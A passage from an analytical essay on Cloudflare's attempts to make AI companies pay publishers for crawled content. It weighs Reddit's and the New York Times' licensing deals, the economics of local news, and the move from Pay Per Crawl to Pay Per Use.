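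Google told Edwards that sites can opt out of AI crawling without losing referrals or advertising. This is true of the uses covered by a setting called Google-Extended, which lets a site keep its pages out of training for Gemini, Google's family of models, and out of the material Gemini looks up. Cohen said Cloudflare had every sign that Google obeys the setting. But in 2025 it did not cover AI Overviews, which publishers blame for their lost readers.

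In September 2025 Prince offered to bet Thompson that Google would let publishers opt out of AI Overviews within twelve months, and added that regulators would gladly force it to if it refused. Cloudflare increased the pressure the following summer with *Your site, your rules* (2026), which sorted crawlers into search, agent and training, and announced that from September 15 new sites would by default block agent and training crawlers on pages with ads. But some crawlers combine these purposes, so The Next Web (2026) pointed out that publishers who block Googlebot, Microsoft's Bing crawler or Apple's crawler risk disappearing from that company's search results.

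On September 15, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced a compromise with Apple, Google and Microsoft that lets a site refuse AI training and stay in search. Google and Apple honor the refusal, but Microsoft's support for it through robots.txt was still pending that day, according to *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026).

This is real progress on training, but it does not settle Prince's bet. An AI Overview retrieves pages when someone searches, so a site can be absent from the training data and still lose readers to the answer. A site that can refuse to let Google train on its pages has that permission to sell, but it has much less to sell for retrieval as long as Google can take the page in exchange for a search listing. The dispute continued later that month, when, according to Rijo, Prince discussed on the Decoder podcast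 what he expected Google to concede on crawling.

### Cloudflare's power and profit

Thompson asked Prince how he could justify using Cloudflare's power to force a new business model on the web after years of saying the company did not want power over content. Prince distinguished between stopping unwanted traffic, which has always been Cloudflare's business, and deciding whether content is good. This distinction is a better defense against the accusation of censorship than against the accusation of gatekeeping. Cohen said site owners make the real choices, but she also called changing Cloudflare's defaults the only way to create a market. That would not be true if defaults had little effect.

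Prince argues that Cloudflare's power is also limited because a customer needs only "30 seconds to leave", as Rijo reports. This protects publishers that dislike Cloudflare's terms, but it does much less for AI companies, which have to deal with Cloudflare wherever publishers use it and can't avoid it by changing their own supplier. Thompson worried that strict rules for newcomers such as Perplexity could entrench Google. Prince replied that Cloudflare had not blocked retrieval by anyone, including Perplexity, and that OpenAI had shown a challenger could respect publishers' wishes and still compete.

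Cloudflare could also earn a great deal as the middleman. At the KeyBanc event Prince suggested that 30 percent of $10 billion would be "a good take", then said that such a cut was almost certainly illegal under antitrust law. That cut would be $3 billion a year, well above Cloudflare's 2024 revenue of about $1.7 billion. Creators would get the remaining $7 billion, which by Prince's own estimate is too little to replace their advertising revenue. A month later he told Thompson that the vast majority of the money should go to the people who do the work. He has not committed Cloudflare to a percentage.

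*Cloudflare vs. the AI Crawlers*, from the newsletter AdTech Explained, suggests a more defensive motive, describing Pay Per Crawl as a last-ditch effort by a company that will lose business if fewer people browse the web. That explanation looked more plausible before machine traffic took off. Prince told Decoder that automated requests might outnumber human ones a thousand to one by about 2031, so Cloudflare could lose many human visits and still have more traffic to handle.

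The angriest attack came from Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator. He called Cloudflare part of an "axis of evil" with Browserbase, a company that provides web browsers for AI agents, and demanded that people "legalize AI agents". Prince told Thompson that the attack confused him and that Tan might be speaking as an investor in Perplexity. That offers a possible motive but doesn't answer the argument. If a person may read a page, it is fair to ask why her software may not read it for her. The better reply, in the founders' letter, is that even an agent acting for a person sees no ads and can spread one subscription among many users.

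### Whether the payments would last

Janice Min's warning about the deals that Meta and Google withdrew implies that even a generous pool could be temporary. She advised publishers not to hand over information to help build platforms whose interests differ from their own. Lichtenberg records no direct answer from Prince, who spoke instead of a possible golden age for content. Prince came closest to answering when he forecast Netflix-style competition over content. But Netflix first licensed other studios' shows and later spent heavily on its own, which is close to what Min fears.

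Prince also hopes for a market with many buyers. He told Brady (2026), in *Bots now outnumber humans on the web*, that he is working towards a world with 500,000 AI companies rather than five. A publisher could then lose one customer with little effect, whereas losing one of only five might close a newsroom.

A shared pool could protect creators better than separate deals if a company that stopped paying lost access to every member's work at once. The threat would be strongest for retrieval, because an answer engine needs current news. It would be weaker for training, because a company that left would keep whatever its models had already learned.

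## Whether the market would reward reporting and research

Prince expects that in a market for content, AI companies would pay the most for local and original work and the least for another account of a national story. He told Stratechery that local news would become "massively more valuable", and that the more unique a publication's content is, the more it will inevitably earn. He has a stake in this forecast because he and his wife own a local newspaper, the *Park Record*.

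### Reddit and the *New York Times*

Prince's main evidence is that AI companies paid Reddit seven times as much as they paid the *New York Times* for roughly the same amount of text, which he attributes to Reddit's uniqueness.

Prince's payment figures are roughly accurate. He said Reddit earned $120 million from licensing in 2024. Reddit's quarterly results show about $115 million of "other revenue" that year and about $140 million in 2025, and PPC Land describes the category as mainly data licensing. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in July 2025 that Amazon would pay the *Times* between $20 million and $25 million a year. Reddit's "other revenue" in 2025 was therefore 5.6 to 7 times Amazon's annual payment to the *Times*.

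But Reddit had two big customers and the *Times* had one. Reuters put Google's deal with Reddit at about $60 million a year, only 2.4 to 3 times what Amazon pays the *Times*. The *Times* was suing OpenAI and Microsoft at the time, so two of the most likely other buyers were unavailable. News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal* and several other papers, had no such dispute with OpenAI and signed a deal in 2024 that the *Journal* reported could be worth more than $250 million over five years. That would be over $50 million a year from one customer, close to what Google pays Reddit, for papers that Prince considers largely interchangeable.

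Prince's claim that Reddit and the *Times* have equal amounts of text is weaker. He said the token counts were the same "within an order of magnitude", which allows a tenfold difference. If Reddit had seven times as much text, that alone would explain the price gap. The real difference is probably larger. Before its 2024 stock market listing, Reddit told investors that its users had written more than 16 billion comments, while the *Times* puts its archive at more than 13 million articles. At 25 words a comment and 800 words an article, Reddit has about 400 billion words and the *Times* about 10 billion. Much of Reddit is jokes and repetition that a developer would throw away, but on this rough count AI companies paid Reddit less per word than they paid the *Times*.

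Several things other than uniqueness could also explain Reddit's price:

- **New material.** Google and OpenAI bought continuing access to new posts as well as an archive. Newspapers are fresh too, but Reddit's users write far more each day than any newsroom.
- **Bargaining power.** Weiss and colleagues say that publishers who controlled crawlers' access got better deals. Reddit was early and aggressive in doing so.
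- **Legal risk.** Some payments buy peace. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, or about $3,000 a book, regardless of what any book added to its models.
- **Goodwill.** Google has paid news publishers at least $1 billion through a program it launched in 2020, which Press Gazette says many people see as a goodwill or lobbying measure.

Uniqueness probably still matters, because bargaining power does little for a site that a buyer can easily do without. But it isn't enough by itself, since even an irreplaceable site has to stop others from copying its content. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, accusing it of taking posts without paying. Vargas (2026) reports in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* that Reddit will test showing its content only to logged-in users, partly to keep AI companies from scraping it.

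Licensing is also a small part of Reddit's business. Reddit's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $895 million (EconoTimes, *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further*, 2026), of which advertising brought in $847 million (Rijo, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, 2026). That leaves $48 million, or about 5 percent, for everything else, including licensing. Reddit's annual filing for 2025 lists $143.7 million still to come under long-term contracts, mostly for content licensing. That is about one year's worth of such income, so the renewals will be a better test of what the content is worth than the original deals.

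The bigger difficulty for Prince's proposal is that these deals cover whole catalogs. Google pays Reddit the same for a post with the only known fix for an old boiler as for a joke. The money also goes to Reddit, not to the people who wrote the posts. The comparison supports the claim that AI companies will pay for a large source they can't replace, but it provides very little evidence about whether they would pay a particular person for filling a particular gap.

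### Local news

A local newspaper has few substitutes but also few readers. If AI companies paid four dollars a year into the shared pool for each resident, the amount needed to reach Prince's $10 billion, a town of 20,000 people would raise $80,000. Even if the town's newspaper received all of it, that would be about enough to employ one reporter. The money would matter a great deal to some small papers, but it wouldn't be enough to rebuild a newsroom.

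Park City is more promising than most towns because its ski slopes draw visitors from all over the world, so the *Park Record* can fill gaps for people who will never subscribe. A newspaper in a farming county has no such audience for its report on the drainage board.

A pool that paid for novelty could send money from large cities to small towns, because the drainage report would score well even if few people asked about it. AI companies might accept this if they bought local news in bulk. One town's paper hardly affects whether someone subscribes to a chatbot, but a chatbot that can answer local questions almost everywhere is a better product. Weiss and colleagues report that collective licensing, in which many publishers sell together, is growing. This seems more realistic for local papers than bargaining one by one, though the group would still have to decide how to split the money.

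### Scoops that others repeat

The United States Supreme Court confirmed in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that copyright does not cover facts, even those that took hard work to collect. In 1918 the same court had stopped a news agency from taking the Associated Press's fresh reports and selling them as its own, but later courts have read that decision narrowly.

A newspaper might spend three months establishing that a mayor took bribes, and thirty other sites might repeat the finding within an hour. An AI company that pays by the page or by the use can save money by relying on one that charges nothing, and that site then gets the reader or the citation even though the newspaper paid for the reporting.

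Prince's pool deals with this better than separate payments do, although he hasn't defended it on these grounds. Each company's contribution depends on how many users it has, so it saves nothing by using a free rewrite instead of the original. A novelty rule would then direct the money to the newspaper that published first. Cloudflare could help establish who that was, because it can see when pages change on a fifth of the web. The rule would still need an exception for independent confirmation.

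### Costly investigations and free research

Some investigations find nothing, and an AI company can't commission one by identifying a gap, because the missing information is usually secret. Suppose an investigation costs $200,000 and one in four leads to a story. Each published story would then have to earn $800,000 to cover the cost of all four investigations. At one cent per use, it would need to appear in 80 million answers.

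How much such work is used is also a poor guide to its value. In *Democracy's Detectives* (2016), the Stanford scholar James Hamilton studied a newspaper series on failures in North Carolina's probation system. He estimated that the series cost about $200,000 and produced around $62 million in public benefits in the first year of the reforms that followed, mainly because fewer people were murdered. The people whose lives were saved benefited without having to ask anyone about probation.

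Prince's "Academy Awards of Content" would suit this kind of reporting better than payment per answer, because judges could wait until they knew what an investigation had achieved. But a prize comes too late to pay the reporter's salary. A large newspaper can finance ten investigations in the hope that one wins, while a small one may not survive the first failure. Newspapers have long covered such losses with income from sport, recipes and classified ads, and they would still need such income if prizes were introduced.

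Archives hold work that is already done, and if a model has learned from it, there may be no gap left to fill. The exceptions are archives that crawlers have never reached, such as old local papers on microfilm. Digiday reports that Google is willing to pay for controlled access, which could include archives, but not to learn from material that is already open to it. So an archive owner's earnings may depend more on having kept the archive closed than on what it contains.

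A new research result on a public server may fill a gap in human knowledge and earn nothing, because any crawler can fetch it. That creates an awkward incentive for scientists, who usually want others to read their work and whose funders often require them to publish it free of charge. Most scientists live on salaries and grants, so they lose less than journalists do when readers stop visiting websites. When research is behind a paywall, the publisher often collects the money. Taylor & Francis sold Microsoft access to its academic books and journals in 2024 for an initial $10 million, and some of its authors complained that nobody had consulted them. The proposal could help independent analysts and product reviewers more, because they depend on readers and can restrict access to their work.

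### From Pay Per Crawl to Pay Per Use

Cloudflare's first payment system, Pay Per Crawl, did not try to measure any of this. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) explains how it worked at launch:

1. A site's owner sets one price per fetch for the whole site, then decides whether to let each crawler in free, charge it or block it.
2. A crawler's operator registers with Cloudflare and adds a cryptographic signature to each request, so that nobody else can pose as that crawler.
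3. When the crawler requests a page, Cloudflare responds with the price, and the crawler can repeat the request with an agreement to pay. The operator can also include a maximum price in the first request. If the site charges no more than that, Cloudflare delivers the page at the site's price.
4. Cloudflare records a charge for each page it delivers, bills the operator and passes the money to the publisher.

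Cloudflare did not give a typical price, and the sample messages in its launch post leave the amounts blank. According to its documentation, Cloudflare pays publishers monthly once they have earned a minimum amount, and publishers have to ask its staff for their current balance because the dashboard does not show it. EMARKETER's *Cloudflare marketplace lets websites charge AI bots for scraping* lists Condé Nast, *Time*, the Associated Press, *Adweek* and *Fortune* among the early participants.

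Under the flat price, a publisher charged the same for its best investigation as for its cookie policy. In December 2025, Cloudflare's *Pay Per Crawl (Private beta)* (2025) announced custom pricing and a tool to help crawlers find content for sale. Custom prices let a publisher ask more for work it considers rare, but the buyer has to decide whether to trust that judgement before seeing the page.

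By July 2026 Cloudflare considered the crawl "a crude measure of value". Conroy pointed out that an AI company might fetch a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it. Cloudflare began changing the system to Pay Per Use, with two partners that pay in different ways.

Publishers opt in to Ceramic's trial through Cloudflare. Ceramic pays them each time their content appears in search results, even if the AI system then leaves it out of its answer. With You.com, AI agents buy specific pieces of premium content on demand, with no prior commitment. PPC Land reported at the time that neither arrangement had a public price.

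Pay Per Use entered beta on September 30, 2026. AI companies report what they use, and Cloudflare handles the billing, the payouts and the reports to publishers. On the same day, Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) introduced a companion system that charges AI agents for each request. This system covers data feeds and software tools, and its first sellers include Ceramic and Stocktwits, a social network for investors.

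### Payment for use and payment for novelty

Pay Per Use is fairer than Pay Per Crawl, but it does no more to reward creators for filling gaps. The table uses invented figures to compare the methods. Each fetch or use earns one cent, and a separate novelty fund splits $1,000 among pages according to how many facts each was the first to report.

| Page | Fetches | Uses | Facts reported first | Paid by fetch | Paid by use | From novelty fund |
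|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only report of a council vote | 20 | 40 | 5 | $0.20 | $0.40 | $250 |
| Original report of a national story | 500 | 5,000 | 15 | $5 | $50 | $750 |
| Summary of the national story | 500 | 20,000 | 0 | $5 | $200 | $0 |
| Help page that never changes | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | $100 | $0 | $0 |

Payment by use is an improvement because the help page no longer earns the most. But the summary now earns four times as much as the report it summarizes and 500 times as much as the only report of the council vote. Use measures demand, much as clicks did, although shocking headlines may have less effect on a machine choosing sources for an answer than on a person choosing what to click.

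The novelty fund has its own flaw, which is that it pays nothing for a summary, even the one that helped the most people. Wikipedia forbids original research, so its articles aren't supposed to be the first to report anything, yet few people would call them worthless. Explaining things well also takes work, and a market that paid only for new facts would produce less good explanation.

One compromise would be to pay a source for each use according to how much worse the answer would have been without it. The summary would then lose most of its income, since the original could replace it. The council report would keep all of its income, but that is only 40 cents. To support the reporter, the price of each use would have to rise when few people need a fact but need it badly.

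You.com's arrangement may have the most promise here, because an agent buys a particular item instead of adding to a count of uses. A property developer deciding whether to buy a field might pay $50 to learn how the council voted on building there. One such sale would earn as much as 5,000 uses at a cent each. The arrangement wouldn't help with news that matters only a little to each person in town, which describes much of what councils do.

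### Page changes

A year after Prince proposed scoring content by how much it furthers knowledge, Weiss and colleagues at Cloudflare wrote that content valuation was "still unresolved" and that better discovery had to come before better pricing. That order makes sense because an AI company can't bid for a council report it doesn't know exists. It also starts with the part of the problem that Cloudflare is best equipped to solve.

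The clearest sign so far of demand from a major AI company concerns discovery. Southern (2026) reports in *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* that, according to Prince, OpenAI pays for hints about when pages have changed. But a hint's value comes roughly from reducing unnecessary crawling and getting new material to OpenAI sooner, and hints flag corrected typos as well as scoops. They could also reduce what publishers earn from Pay Per Crawl, because AI companies would no longer pay to fetch unchanged pages again.

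Southern also reports that sites may charge less to agents that state the purpose of their visit. This could bring the market closer to Prince's original idea than the change hints do. If fifty agents visit a newspaper's site looking for the school board's new budget and don't find it, the editor learns of a gap that people want filled and can send someone to the next meeting.
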